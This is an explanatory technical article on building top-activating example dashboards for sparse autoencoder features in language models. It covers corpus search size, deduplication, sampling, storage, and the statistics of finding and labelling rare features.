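# Top-activating example dashboards for sparse features: how many tokens to search and how sample size affects interpretation

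## What a feature dashboard shows

A feature dashboard is a page about one small component inside a language model. It mostly shows passages of text on which that component was unusually active. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, read the passages and decide what the component responds to. Often they have a second language model do this instead.

A dashboard's makers run a body of text through the model, record the feature's activation at every token and keep the passages with the highest values. The passages shown depend on the feature, how much text was searched and which results the makers chose to display. If twenty passages are all about one bridge, the feature may represent that bridge, or it may represent something broader and activate most strongly on passages about the bridge.

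### From activations to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, the activation vector, which later layers use to predict the next token. Single entries in the list, called neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to Korean text, web requests, English dialogue and academic citations. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each its own combination of neurons.

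A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each learned direction is a feature. Training penalises both the gap between the original vector and the rewritten one and the total strength of the features in use. The second penalty pushes most features to zero at most tokens. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and learned sets of 512 to 131,072 features. They studied a set of 4,096 most closely.

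The half of the SAE that measures features is the encoder. For feature i it computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU( wᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ )

where x is the activation vector, c is a learned offset common to all features, wᵢ is a list of weights belonging to feature i, and bᵢ is a single number that usually acts as a threshold. ReLU replaces any negative result with zero.

In an invented model with three neurons, x − c at some token is (2, −1, 0.5). Feature A has weights (0.8, −0.4, 0.2) and b = −0.6, so its value is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 1.5. Feature B has weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) and b = −0.8, which gives −0.2, and ReLU turns that into 0. At the next token, x − c is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Feature A now comes to −0.1, which ReLU also turns into 0. To rebuild the first vector, the other half of the SAE multiplies the direction of each feature above zero by that feature's value, which is 1.5 for feature A, then sums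 the results and adds the offset back.

The value 1.5 is feature A's activation at that token. A feature is active, or fires, wherever its activation is above zero. Its density is the fraction of tokens in a corpus on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues put the typical density of their features between one token in a thousand and one in a million.

Training produces a numbered list of directions, with no descriptions of what they mean. Anyone who wants to watch for a particular feature, or change the model's behaviour by increasing its activation, first needs a label, which is a short description of what the feature responds to. There are too many features for people to write every label. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature dashboards, lets users search more than 50 million features and similar directions, partly by the text of their labels.

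Machine-written labels vary widely in quality. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had GPT-4 label the first five features of one SAE. They scored each label by having a language model predict activations from it and correlating those predictions with the real activations. A label about the letter W scored 0.55, one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, although it reads as fluently as the others.

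### One dashboard, panel by panel

Feature 56426 belongs to Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs that the OpenMOSS group trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Its SAE has about 131,000 features and works on the layer 17 residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model adds to. The number 56426 is only the feature's position in the SAE's list of features.

**Search settings and density.** Neuronpedia built this dashboard from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens in total, taken from SlimPajama, a public text corpus. The feature's density is 0.008%, or eight tokens in every 100,000, so the search should contain about 250 tokens on which it fires. Twenty examples, each built around one of those tokens, would cover about a twelfth of them. The number of active tokens depends on the size of the search as well as the density. Neuronpedia gives the same density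 for a feature of a Gemma model after searching 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, which amounts to nearly 10,000 active tokens.

The top examples panel lists the passages with the highest activations, strongest first, and colours each token by the feature's strength there. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prints such examples for a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, using white for tokens with no activation and deep orange for the strongest. The excerpts, about a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, a guard on the bridge and a drive to reach it before sunset, have only the bridge in common.

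Which tokens are coloured matters as much as the topic of the text. For feature 56426, a reader would check whether the colour falls on the word "example" or on its neighbours. Only text up to and including the coloured token can have caused the activation, because this kind of model computes each token's vector without access to later tokens. Words to the right can still help a reader interpret the feature, since they show what the model was about to predict.

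**Activation histogram.** A histogram counts the active tokens at each activation strength, and usually shows far more weak activations than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues coloured theirs by content where they could. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Arabic script's share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5, so the top examples alone would not reveal that most of the weakest activations are on other text.

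**Examples from weaker bands.** A dashboard can also show weaker activations by dividing the range between zero and the maximum into bands and sampling a few passages from each. Templeton and colleagues found that the Golden Gate Bridge feature activated weakly on other monuments, similar bridges and nearby tourist attractions. These may be related ideas that the feature represents faintly, or interference from neighbouring features, so whether to include them in the label is a matter of judgement.

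**Promoted and suppressed tokens.** This panel relates the feature to the model's output. For a feature in the residual stream, the software multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This requires no search for examples, so a small search can't distort the results, and the panel is a useful check on a label written from examples.

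For feature 56426 the check is weak. "/example" and "how" are near the top at 0.07, but most of the list consists of fragments such as "idian" and "utherford" at 0.06, and the suppressed tokens are equally miscellaneous. The panel is more informative for feature 26625. Its Neuronpedia label is about technical descriptions of user interfaces, but its promoted tokens include "typical", "example", "sample" and the Turkish word for "example". A reader who saw only the label would miss this mismatch. The label may be wrong, or the feature may fire in software documentation where an example is about to follow. The top examples could show which explanation is right.

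The coherence of the promoted tokens matters more than the size of their scores, which depends on how each SAE scales its directions. A feature of another SAE on Neuronpedia promotes a dozen or so spellings and fragments of "dashboard" with scores up to 2.17, but the higher scores do not make it twenty times as clear as feature 26625. The calculation also skips every layer between the feature and the output. This shortcut was defensible in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where a feature's effect on the scores is close to linear, but it is less accurate at layer 17 of a deep model.

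GPT-4o mini labelled feature 56426 as "instances of the word 'example,' particularly in contexts illustrating specific concepts or instances". The labelling method is based on one that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI developed for neurons, in which the labelling model receives a list of tokens paired with their activations. The promoted tokens weakly support the label. The dashboard can't show whether the feature fires on every use of the word, because it only includes passages where the feature fired.

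A feature can miss some instances of the pattern it responds to. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires only on apostrophes but misses many of them, while other features respond to the apostrophes in "we'll" and in "don't". The Arabic feature does not fire on the prefix meaning "the", where a different Arabic feature fires instead.

### Where the design came from

Before SAEs, researchers collected the inputs that most activated single neurons, first in image networks and later in language models. One well-known image neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bills and colleagues automated the interpretation of language model neurons by having GPT-4 write an explanation and then predict activations from it. They scored the predictions on a mixture of top-activating examples and random text. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that random text almost never activates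 a unit that fires rarely, so for such units the test mostly measures whether an explanation can separate large activations from zero.

Anthropic's dashboards of October 2023, which Bricken and colleagues published for 90 learned sets of features, deliberately included weaker activations. The researchers thought their earlier work had relied too heavily on maximal examples, since many neurons that seem to have a single meaning at their strongest activations turn out to mix several at weaker ones. They divided each feature's range into evenly spaced intervals (eleven in the main text, though the labelling instructions imply thirteen) and sampled from each. One author scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons for interpretability, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. On a scale with a maximum of 14, the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the stronger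 intervals fitted their interpretations better than the weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues kept the intervals in May 2024 but were less concerned about the weakest activations, reasoning that the largest have the most effect on the model's behaviour. The open-source tool *SAEDashboard* began as a replication of Anthropic's pages.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

A dashboard and its label depend on four separate quantities, any of which might appear in a paper as the "number of examples" or the "amount of data".

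| Quantity | Value in the 2023 dashboards | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens searched | 100 million | Which contexts can turn up at all |
| Examples shown | 20 in the top interval, plus samples from weaker ones | How much of what turned up a reader sees |
| Excerpt length | 9 tokens | How much surrounding text comes with each example |
| Examples used for testing | 60 per feature | How precisely one can measure a label's fit |

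Searching more tokens helps when a feature is rare. Bricken and colleagues searched 100 million tokens and found no examples for 168 of their 4,096 features, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. A larger search may find text for some of these features. It cannot find kinds of text that the corpus lacks, and if the dashboard shows only the top twenty passages, weaker activations will still be hidden.

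Showing more examples addresses a different problem. If a feature fires on several kinds of text and the search has found them all, a longer or better spread list lets the reader see more than one kind. But the list can only include passages the search found, and twenty more from the very top may only show the same kind of text as the first twenty.

A reader can see what activated a feature only if the excerpt is long enough to include it. The 2023 dashboards displayed four tokens on each side of the chosen one, which is enough for a feature that responds to a word but too few for one that depends on the subject of the previous paragraph. Longer excerpts fix this without adding more examples, but only text within the prompt can have influenced the activation. In a search over 128-token prompts, that means at most 127 earlier tokens. The displayed excerpt is often shorter than the prompt.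 For example, one of the labelling methods on Neuronpedia gives the labelling model 24 tokens around the peak activation.

Test examples measure how well a label predicts activations but don't improve the label. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude up to 49 examples to write each label, then had it predict activations on 60 other examples of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per feature. Using separate test examples guards against a label that only describes the passages it came from. More test examples would make the score steadier but would not reveal a context that the search had missed, because the activating test passages came from the same search.

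The amount of data used to train the SAE is separate from these four numbers. Here it was about 8 billion activation vectors, eighty times the number of tokens in the search. (The language model itself had trained on 100 billion tokens.) Training data determines which features exist and how cleanly each one picks out its context, and Bricken and colleagues judged that more of it made their features sharper. The features are fixed before anyone builds a dashboard, so a longer search can find more examples of a badly learned feature but can't improve it. Even if an SAE was trained on billions of tokens, a dashboard built from three million gives little evidence for a rare feature's label, however good the feature is.

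## Running the search and keeping the strongest examples

The search behind a dashboard is a loop over text. For every feature it has to produce the passages where the feature is strongest, a random sample of all the passages where it fires, and the activation histogram. A program can collect all of this in one pass over the corpus. In outline, with illustrative settings:

```
for each document in a random sample of the corpus:
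    for each 128-token prompt cut from the document:
        x = model(prompt), stopped at the SAE's layer   # one vector per token
        a = encode(x)                                   # tokens × features, mostly 0
        set a to 0 at beginning-of-sequence tokens
        for each feature f that is active in the prompt:
            add every activation of f to histogram[f]
            offer f's strongest token to top[f]         # 200 places, one per document
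            offer a random active token to sample[f]    # 200 places
for each feature f:
    go down top[f], skipping near-duplicates, until 20 remain
    save those 20 excerpts, sample[f] and histogram[f]
```

Most of these lines can go wrong in a way that leaves the dashboard looking normal.

### Sampling and cutting the text

Scripts often read from the start of a file when they should take a random sample. Delphi is an open-source labelling pipeline from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The example command in its documentation, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), uses the first 10 million tokens of a public dataset. This is harmless if the dataset is already shuffled. If it is sorted by source, the first 10 million tokens could all be computer code, and every feature would then appear to be about code.

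Long documents cause a related problem, since a novel of 200,000 tokens would take up 4% of a search of 4.72 million. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) cut every document off at 1,024 tokens when gathering text to train its SAEs. A search can use the same cap, but it will then miss the later parts of long documents. Some programs join documents end to end before cutting, so some prompts contain text from two documents. An activation in the second document may then depend on text from the first.

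All prompts have the same length so that a graphics processor can run many at once. That length also limits how much earlier text a feature can respond to. If a feature fires only after at least 100 tokens of a legal contract, it can fire at only the last 28 positions (22%) of a 128-token prompt, but at 90% of the positions in a 1,024-token prompt. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that some features fire on longer prompts but not on 256-token ones. Dashboards often use much shorter prompts than the SAE's training did. For one Llama Scope SAE, Neuronpedia lists a training length of 1,024 tokens and a dashboard length of 128.

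Even when the prompt is long enough, the excerpt taken from it can be too short. Paulo and colleagues gave their labelling model 32-token excerpts and expected to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. Longer excerpts would have meant using fewer examples or a more expensive labelling model. It makes sense to save the whole prompt and trim it later.

### Tokens that swamp the list

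Developers train many models with a special beginning-of-sequence token at the start of every text. In *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, Lin (2025) warns users of Neuronpedia's search tool that activations on this token can be high enough to obscure other results. The tool has a button for hiding these activations.

Nothing precedes the marker, so the model computes the same vector for it in every prompt. A feature that fires on the marker therefore fires at the same strength in all 36,864 prompts of a search. If that strength is high, the top twenty examples will all show the marker, each followed by unrelated text. The feature's density will also be at least 1 in 128, or 0.78%, even if it almost never fires on real text. That is about a hundred times the density of feature 56426.

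Activations on the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text may mean very little. He and colleagues left these tokens out of their training data, so their SAEs never learned to reconstruct the vectors there. Paulo and colleagues discarded such activations for Gemma after hearing that its SAEs had not been trained on those tokens either.

The marker should stay in the prompt, because removing it would change the activations at other tokens. The program should ignore the marker's activations when updating both the histogram and the examples. If it filters only the examples, they will look fine but the density will be wrong. In Delphi, this filter is off by default. Chat transcripts also contain markers around each turn. Whether to ignore those is harder to decide, since a feature might have a real connection with the start of a reply.

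### Keeping the strongest passages without repeats

For each feature, the program keeps a list of the strongest passages so far. It compares each new passage with the weakest one on the list and replaces that one if the new passage is stronger. The list stays the same size however long the search runs. The work is also easy to split. If eight machines each search an eighth of the corpus and keep their own top twenty, the overall top twenty must be among those 160 passages, and the program can find them by sorting.

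A feature often fires on several tokens in a row, so a list of its strongest tokens would be of little use. Taking only the strongest token from each prompt solves that, but several prompts may come from one document. He et al. note that activations at different positions in a document tend to be highly correlated. A 3,000-token article about the Golden Gate Bridge yields 23 full prompts, enough to fill a top-twenty list. A reader might then mistake one piece of evidence for twenty independent ones. Image SAEs have a similar problem. OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.visuals*, the documentation for an image SAE viewer, includes a warning that one image can appear more than once among the top images if several of its patches activate the feature strongly. For text, the remedy is to store a document number with each passage and allow each document only one place in the list.

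Document numbers don't identify copied text, because licence notices, cookie banners and syndicated news stories appear on thousands of web pages, and each page counts as a separate document. If two prompts are identical up to a certain token, the feature has the same activation there, apart from rounding, so a run of equal values at the top of a list suggests copied text. If the copies begin at different points in their prompts, the values will differ slightly, and the program has to compare the words.

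One common method of finding near-duplicates breaks each passage into overlapping runs of five words, then divides the number of runs two passages share by the number of distinct runs in the pair. For example, two 30-word excerpts that differ by one word in the middle have 26 runs each. Five runs in each excerpt contain the changed word, so the two share 21 of 31 distinct runs, or 68%. A cut-off of 80% might work for whole documents but would treat this pair as different, so short excerpts need a lower one. The comparison should cover the words around the strongest token, because two otherwise unrelated pages can share the sentence that activates the feature.

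Removing copies shortens the list, so the outline above keeps 200 candidates to show 20. The program goes down the list and compares each candidate with those it has already accepted, stopping when it has 20. If there are no copies, that takes 190 comparisons per feature.

Deduplication can mislead readers. If most of the 200 candidates are copies of one licence notice, the feature may detect that notice specifically. A dashboard that shows the notice once, followed by nineteen weaker passages on other subjects, makes the feature look incoherent. Printing the number of copies beside each example would prevent this.

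### A random sample and a histogram from the same pass

A feature may fire 30 times or 300,000 times, and the total isn't known until the search ends. Reservoir sampling makes it possible to collect a random sample anyway. To end up with m passages, the program stores the first m in which the feature fires. For each later passage in which it fires, the t-th overall, the program draws a random whole number from 1 to t. If the number is m or less, the new passage replaces the stored passage with that number. Otherwise, the program discards the new passage.

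At every stage, each passage so far has the same chance, m/t, of being in the reservoir. For the newest passage this follows directly from the draw. An older passage had a chance of m/(t − 1) before the draw, and the draw removes any given stored passage with probability 1/t. Its chance is now

m/(t − 1) × (1 − 1/t) = m/t.

If the sample has room for 200 passages and a feature fires in 1,800, each of those passages has a one-in-nine chance of being kept. The sample will include only about two of the 18 strongest, so the program still needs a separate list of top examples.

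The reservoir should be larger than the number of examples a reader will see, because testing a label also requires passages. Paulo and colleagues gave their labelling model 40 examples per feature. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI describes a test that uses 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 20 that do not activate the feature. Writing and testing a label at that scale requires 90 different activating passages. Non-activating passages don't need a reservoir for each feature, since most random prompts will work for most features.

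The histogram's bins need a range, but the maximum activation is unknown until the search ends. Making each bin 20% wider than the one before solves this, because 64 such bins cover activations from 0.001 to over 100. Storing 64 four-byte counts for each of 131,072 features takes 34 MB. The same counts also give each feature's density.

### What to store

In this example, the SAE has 131,072 features, with about 50 active at each token, as in the wider Llama Scope SAEs. The search covers 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 4,718,592 tokens.

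Storing every activation as a four-byte number, zeros included, takes 131,072 × 4,718,592 × 4 bytes, or about 2.5 TB. Without the zeros there are 50 × 4,718,592 activations, about 236 million. Each needs four bytes for its strength and four for the feature's number, which comes to 1.9 GB. Keeping only twenty excerpts per feature, with a strength for each of their 128 tokens, takes 131,072 × 20 × 128 × 4 bytes, or 1.3 GB. The excerpts can all refer to one stored copy of the 4.72 million tokens, which adds only 19 MB.

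| What the program stores | 4.72 million tokens | 122 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every activation, zeros included | 2.5 TB | 64 TB |
| Non-zero activations only | 1.9 GB | 49 GB |
| Twenty 128-token excerpts per feature | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB |

At the smaller size, keeping all the non-zero activations takes little more storage than keeping twenty excerpts. Delphi does this, saving the activations with their locations and the tokens, split into files by feature, and building the passages afterwards. Researchers can then change the number of examples, the excerpt length or the rule for duplicates without running the model again. Saving every activation takes more space as the search grows, reaching 400 GB at a billion tokens, while the running lists stay the same size. The space needed also depends on how many features are active per token. One Gemma 2 9B SAE on Neuronpedia averages 120,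 and its non-zero activations would take 4.5 GB for 4.72 million tokens.

Working memory is a separate constraint, because the encoder has to compute the zeros before the program can discard them. A batch of 64 prompts produces over a billion activations, which take up 4.3 GB. *SAEDashboard* limits memory use by handling the features in groups, and its sample code uses groups of 64. An SAE with 131,072 features has 2,048 such groups, so a program that reran the model for each group would have to process the sample 2,048 times. The program can instead run the model once and save its activation vectors, which takes 39 GB for Llama-3.1-8B at 4,096 two-byte numbers per token.

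### Why one pass serves every feature

Running the language model takes most of the computation, and the amount is the same whether a researcher wants one feature or all of them. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 16 billion per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. Encoding all 131,072 features adds about 1.1 billion operations per token, or 7%. If the run stops halfway through the model, at the SAE's layer, the increase is closer to 14%. The full search takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under 15 minutes.

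The search amounts to 36 tokens per feature when divided among all 131,072 features. A researcher who wants to label only ten features has to process the same text, which comes to 472,000 tokens per feature. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object to corpus scans for this reason and instead test single features on short made-up prompts.

Labelling costs do not fall in the same way, because every label needs its own call to a labelling model. EleutherAI's 2024 pipeline sent about 960 tokens per feature to its labelling model, usually the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, compared with 36 tokens per feature for the search. Paulo and colleagues put the price of their later setup at $200 per million features. For a whole SAE, a search ten times as long would still process fewer tokens than the labelling, and usually with a smaller model, so saving money on the search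 makes little sense.

### Published search settings

The table lists the settings behind some widely used dashboards and labelling pipelines. A dash marks an unconfirmed value.

| Dashboards or pipeline | Source | Tokens searched | Prompt length | Corpus | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 dashboards | Bricken and colleagues | 100 million | — | — | 20 in the top interval, plus samples from weaker ones |
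| GPT-2 Small SAEs | Neuronpedia | 3.15 million | 128 | OpenWebText | — |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 2B | Neuronpedia | 4.72 million | 128 | The Pile, "uncopyrighted" version | — |
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | Neuronpedia | 3.15 million | 128 | The Pile, "uncopyrighted" version | — |
| Llama Scope, 131,072 features | Neuronpedia | 3.15 million | 128 | SlimPajama | — |
| Delphi | Paulo and colleagues | 10 million | 256 | RedPajama-v2 | 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for the labelling model |
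| *SAEDashboard* sample code | *SAEDashboard* | 1,000 prompts | — | User's choice | — |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 12B | Neuronpedia | 122 million | 512 | LMSYS and OpenAssistant chats | — |

Each Neuronpedia row comes from a single feature's page, so other layers of the same release may have different settings. Token counts are the number of prompts multiplied by their length. Gemma Scope 2 dates from December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B-IT* page. An SAE with about 262,000 features for the larger Gemma 3 27B has the same search settings on Neuronpedia. Qwen-Scope, a 2026 collection of SAEs used by Liu and colleagues, has no row because its search settings are unconfirmed.

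The number of examples a dashboard keeps is harder to find than the size of its search. Papers more often report how many examples the labelling model received. For example, He et al. sent GPT-4o the 20 strongest passages for each Llama Scope feature, but the Neuronpedia pages for those features may show a different number.

The search sizes don't scale with the sizes of the SAEs. The Llama Scope SAE in the table has eight times as many features as the Gemma 2 2B one, but its search covered a third fewer tokens, which gives 24 tokens per feature compared with 288 for Gemma 2 2B. The searches for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 9B and Llama Scope all used 24,576 prompts, which suggests that this was a default setting.

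*SAEDashboard*'s sample code uses far less text than any of the published searches. At 128 tokens each, its 1,000 prompts would contain 128,000 tokens, and feature 56426 would fire about ten times, too few to fill a list of twenty examples. Delphi's documentation recommends at least 10 million tokens, on which the same feature would fire about 800 times.

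## How many tokens a rare feature needs

A search of N tokens should find about Np activations of a feature with density p. The actual number varies by chance, and for a rare feature it can easily be zero.

### Counting rules for independent tokens

Suppose that tokens are independent, so that an activation at one token makes an activation at the next no more likely. The feature is inactive at any one token with probability 1 − p, and at all N tokens with probability

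(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ exp(−Np).

The approximation is very close when p is small. For a 95% chance of at least one activation, exp(−Np) must equal 0.05, so Np must be ln 20, or about 3. The search therefore needs about 3/p tokens, which is three million for a feature that fires on one token in a million.

One example is too few to write a label from. If a dashboard has room for twenty, a search with Np = 20 still isn't large enough, because the count will fall short of twenty nearly half the time. The number of activations roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k activations is

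exp(−Np) × (Np)ᵏ / k!

Summing this from k = 0 to k = 19 gives the chance of finding fewer than twenty examples. That chance is 47% when Np is 20 and 5% when Np is about 28, so a 95% chance of finding at least twenty requires about 28/p tokens. EleutherAI's setup, which needs 90 activating passages to write and test a label, would require about 106/p tokens for the same 95% chance.

The table gives the expected number of activations for five densities and four search sizes. If the chance of finding none is above 0.1%, it is shown in brackets.

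| Density | 0.5 million tokens | 4.72 million | 10 million | 100 million | Tokens for a 95% chance of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 4,720 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 28,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 472 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 280,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 (0.7%) | 47 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5 (61%) | 4.7 (0.9%) | 10 | 100 | 28 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.05 (95%) | 0.47 (62%) | 1 (37%) | 10 | 280 million |

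By the same rule, a search of N tokens will usually find twenty examples of a feature whose density is at least 28/N. That limit is one in 170,000 tokens for a search of 4.72 million, and one in 3.6 million for a search of 100 million. Features with densities well above the limit have plenty of examples, although a larger search can still change which passages rank highest.

Larger SAEs tend to have rarer features. The average density of an SAE's features is the average number active per token divided by the total number of features. For the Llama Scope SAE with about 50 of 131,072 features active, the average is one in 2,600 tokens. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 12 million working features, with fewer than 300 active per token, so its average is below one in 40,000. Common features raise these averages, and many features are much rarer.

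Templeton and colleagues also measured how common a concept had to be before an SAE learned a feature for it. They counted how often the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods appeared in text similar to the training data. An SAE became more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the SAE's number of working features. For the largest SAE, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. If the feature fires only on those mentions, finding twenty examples takes about 340 million tokens. The search can be smaller if the feature also fires on text that describes the concept without naming it.

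### What it means to find nothing

A feature with no activations in a search may be dead, meaning that it never fires on any text, or it may just be rare. A search of N tokens would miss a feature with a density of 3/N or more at most 5% of the time. An empty result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the density is below about 3/N, but it can't show that the density is zero.

Templeton and colleagues classed a feature as dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their SAE with one million features, 35% in the one with four million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. Inactivity in a sample of this size only shows that a feature's density is probably below three in 10 million. A feature that fires on average once in 12 million tokens would be classed as dead 43% of the time, so some of the "dead" features in the largest SAE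 may be working features for rare concepts. Many are probably real failures, though, since the researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

Small counts also give poor estimates of density. If a feature fires four times in 4.72 million tokens, the estimate is 0.85 activations per million tokens, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 2.2. A researcher who wanted twenty examples would need to search between 13 million and 120 million tokens. Because that range is so wide, it is easier to keep searching until twenty examples turn up than to fix the number of tokens in advance.

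### Activations cluster in documents

Tokens in real text aren't independent. A document that mentions a subject once usually mentions it again, and a feature that responds to a language or a file format can fire on many tokens in a row. Bricken and colleagues show their Arabic feature firing on every token of a short passage. Another of their features, which responds to DNA sequences, may not fire on the first few letters of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active feature. A single genetics paper could contain hundreds of its activations.

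Clustering activations within documents leaves their expected number unchanged but makes a search much more likely to find none. If a feature has a density of one in a million and its activations are independent, a search of 4.72 million tokens has an exp(−4.72), or 0.9%, chance of finding none. If the feature instead fires ten times in each document where it appears, the search should find 0.472 such documents on average, and the chance of finding none rises to exp(−0.472), or 62%, the same as for an unclustered feature ten times rarer.

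Searches that find the feature can also be misleading. In the same example, 38% of searches find it, with 12 or 13 activations on average. But in 78% of those successful searches, every activation comes from a single document, which can't be seen from the activation count. If that document is a recipe for lentil soup, a reader may label the feature "lentils" when it responds to recipes, or to numbered lists.

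Counting documents is therefore better than counting tokens. If a feature fires at least once in a fraction q of documents, the same rules apply with q in place of p. Finding one such document with 95% probability takes a search of 3/q documents, and finding twenty takes 28/q. If a search of D documents finds none, q is probably below 3/D. Copies of the same text should count as one document.

How the program samples the text also matters. In the table below, every document is 1,000 tokens long, and the feature fires ten times in one of every 10,000 documents, so its density is again one in a million. All three searches cover about 4.72 million tokens.

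| What the search reads | Where the ten activations fall | Documents sampled | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole documents | Anywhere | 4,720 | 62% |
| One 128-token prompt per document | Scattered at random | 36,864 | 6% |
| One 128-token prompt per document | In one unbroken run | 36,864 | 60% |

Taking one prompt from each document helps a great deal if the activations are scattered, because most prompts from a relevant document will contain at least one, but it barely helps if they all fall in one sentence, which most prompts will miss. To have a 95% chance of finding examples from twenty different documents, a search would need about 280 million tokens if it read whole documents, but only 48 million if it took one prompt from each and the activations were scattered. Spreading the same number of tokens over more documents takes no extra computation, so a search should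 do so wherever possible, unless the feature depends on a long stretch of earlier text, in which case short prompts may never activate it.

Bricken and colleagues spread their sample even more thinly, taking only ten tokens from each context. Their 100 million tokens therefore came from 10 million contexts, and no single Arabic passage could supply more than ten activations.

Clustering varies between features. If each activation is stored with a document number, clustering can be measured by dividing the number of times a feature activates by the number of different documents it activates in. A result near 1 means the token rules are about right. If the result is 10, the search needs to be up to ten times larger than those rules give.

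Several rare features can also depend on the same few documents. In an independent replication published alongside Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda trained an SAE in which more than half the features had densities below one in 10,000. On one input, 95% of those rare features fired. A search that left out text of that kind could miss thousands of features at once.

### Why pairs of features need more text

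Checking whether two features tend to fire together can help catch bad labels. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly features in adjacent layers of the small language model GPT-2 correlate. In one chain of features across six layers, the correlation is 0.96 or more at every step, so the features respond to nearly the same text. Yet the machine-written label is "instances of the word 'panic'" in one layer and "words related to a sense of urgency or crisis" two layers later. At least one of these labels is probably too narrow or too broad.

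Such comparisons rely on tokens where both features fire, which are rarer than tokens where either one does. If two unrelated features each fire on one token in 1,000, they should fire together by chance on one token in a million. If each fires on one token in 10,000, they should fire together on one in 100 million, so finding ten such tokens would take a search of about a billion. Related features fire together more often, but at most as often as the rarer one fires. Suppose feature A fires on one token in 10,000, and feature B also fires on 5% of those. A 95% chance of finding more than ten tokens where A fires requires searching about 170,000 tokens. The same chance of finding more than ten where both fire requires about 3.4 million.

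Balcells and colleagues had 24,576 features in each layer, which makes about 604 million feature pairs across each two adjacent layers. They treated ten or fewer joint activations as none, because a correlation based on so few could be spurious. For layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs had ten or fewer joint activations after 2 million tokens, and 86% still did after 10 million. The number of usable pairs rose from at most 24 million to about 85 million.

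Balcells and colleagues then repeated the correlation over 100 million tokens to check whether 10 million had been enough. This time they counted a pair as empty only if it had no joint activations, a stricter definition than the one behind the 86%. The empty entries from the two searches overlapped by 97.7%, and the average correlation differed by only 0.00019. They concluded that 10 million tokens were sufficient.

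That is reasonable for a map of the whole model, but less reassuring for any particular pair. Most correlations are close to zero at either size, so the average difference would be tiny even if a small share of them changed a lot. Correlations are least reliable for pairs with little data. If two features each fire only once in the search, and by chance on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. Clustering makes such coincidences more likely, because one odd document can activate both features. A list of related features should therefore give both the correlation and the number of documents in which each pair fired together.

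### Features with too few examples

Any search, however large, will leave some features with fewer than twenty documents. Searching more text is practical for moderately rare features. At the processor speed assumed earlier, running an 8-billion-parameter model on 280 million tokens would take about 13 hours. The second search only needs to encode the features that are still short of examples, which saves memory but little time.

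A feature that activates a tenth as often needs ten times as much text. For a feature that activates once in 100 million tokens, the search would take more than five days on the same processor, and clustering could multiply that time further. For a few important features this rare, the short prompts that Liu and colleagues use instead of a corpus search may be more practical.

Another option is to withhold the label. Bricken and colleagues excluded from further analysis every feature that never fired or that fired on fewer than one token in a million. They also skipped automated labelling for the very few remaining features with fewer than 20 examples in total. A missing label is often better than a wrong one, because people who find features by searching through labels may never look at the passages behind them, but have to look when there is no label.

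However, withholding every doubtful label would discard some useful evidence. Four passages about the same bridge, from four unrelated documents, are a good reason to suspect a bridge feature. A dashboard could mark the label as provisional and print the evidence beside it, for example "active on 9 tokens in 4 of 36,864 documents". Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but one workable rule would be to withhold labels for features found in fewer than three documents and mark them provisional up to twenty. The rule counts documents because counting tokens would make a feature with 200 activations in one genetics paper look well supported.

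### When the feature is the problem

More examples won't always produce a good label, because some rare features may have no clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues found that their features often split into two groups by firing frequency. Almost all the features in the more frequent group were interpretable, and almost none in the rarer group were. They suspected that the rarer group was an artefact of SAE training, partly because longer training eliminated more of those features.

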